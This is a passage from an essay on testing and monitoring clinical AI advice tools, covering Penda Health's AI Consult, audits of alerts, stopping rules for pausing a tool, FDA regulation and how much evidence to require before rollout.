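Penda Health's work with AI Consult included several of these checks. Penda logged the colour of each automatic check and called patients after their visits, and experts in the later trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Reviewing red alerts can reveal bad warnings but not missing ones, because the model will often return green when it overlooks a danger. Routine audits should therefore sample green results too.

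The hospital should also rerun a fixed set of its own cases whenever the model changes, and compare the answers case by case. An update that fixes ten errors and introduces ten new ones leaves the total score unchanged, though the new errors may be worse. When a guideline changes, the hospital needs to update the reference answers before rerunning the cases. A hospital may not find out that a model has changed, because a product can run on another company's model. Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover that underlying model too.

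A stopping rule states in advance when the hospital will pause the tool. Suppose reviewers check 200 random cases a month, and the hospital accepts a serious error rate of 0.5%, or one expected error per sample. If the hospital pauses the tool after three or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 8% of months when the true rate is 0.5%. If the true rate rises to 2%, the hospital will pause the tool in about 76% of months. A limit of two errors would catch more real problems but cause many more false alarms, so a single catastrophic error should probably trigger a separate review.

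Regulators are still working out what to require. In September 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform after deployment (Malek, *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices*). Its 2026 discussion paper, which contains 26 questions, also covers monitoring (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The FDA leaves open whether the approaches in the paper would need new legal authority.

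### How much evidence should come first?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) also links the EU's current device rules to delays in patient access.

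Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is largely true of the underlying model, which hospitals can't inspect. But developers can't know how a particular clinic will use the tool, and at Penda the results seemed to depend partly on coaching, so hospitals will need to do some of the testing themselves.

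Delay can harm patients. Suppose a network like Penda, with 120,000 patients a year, waited another year to introduce such a tool. Given the range in Agweyu and colleagues' trial (from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more), waiting could lead to as many as 1,560 avoidable failures or prevent as many as 120. On those figures alone, waiting looks like the worse choice. But the estimate comes from clinics where trained staff checked the advice and most of the illnesses were minor, so it doesn't support releasing a chatbot that treats patients by itself.

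Waiting for evidence also has less effect than it seems to if patients and doctors can use general chatbots in the meantime. Strict rules for medical products might even push people towards tools that nobody has tested for medical use. But good evidence is harder to collect once everyone has a tool, because there is no longer a group without it for comparison. The second Penda trial probably already had this problem.

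For tools that advise clinicians, a randomised rollout avoids much of this conflict. A health system first tests the model on its own past cases, then gives it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, with a stopping rule. Some patients benefit immediately, and the other half provides the comparison. Later versions could go through the fixed set of cases instead of a new trial, since developers would often replace a model before its full trial ended. A system that acts without a clinician should meet a higher standard before release, because there may be nobody to catch its mistakes.
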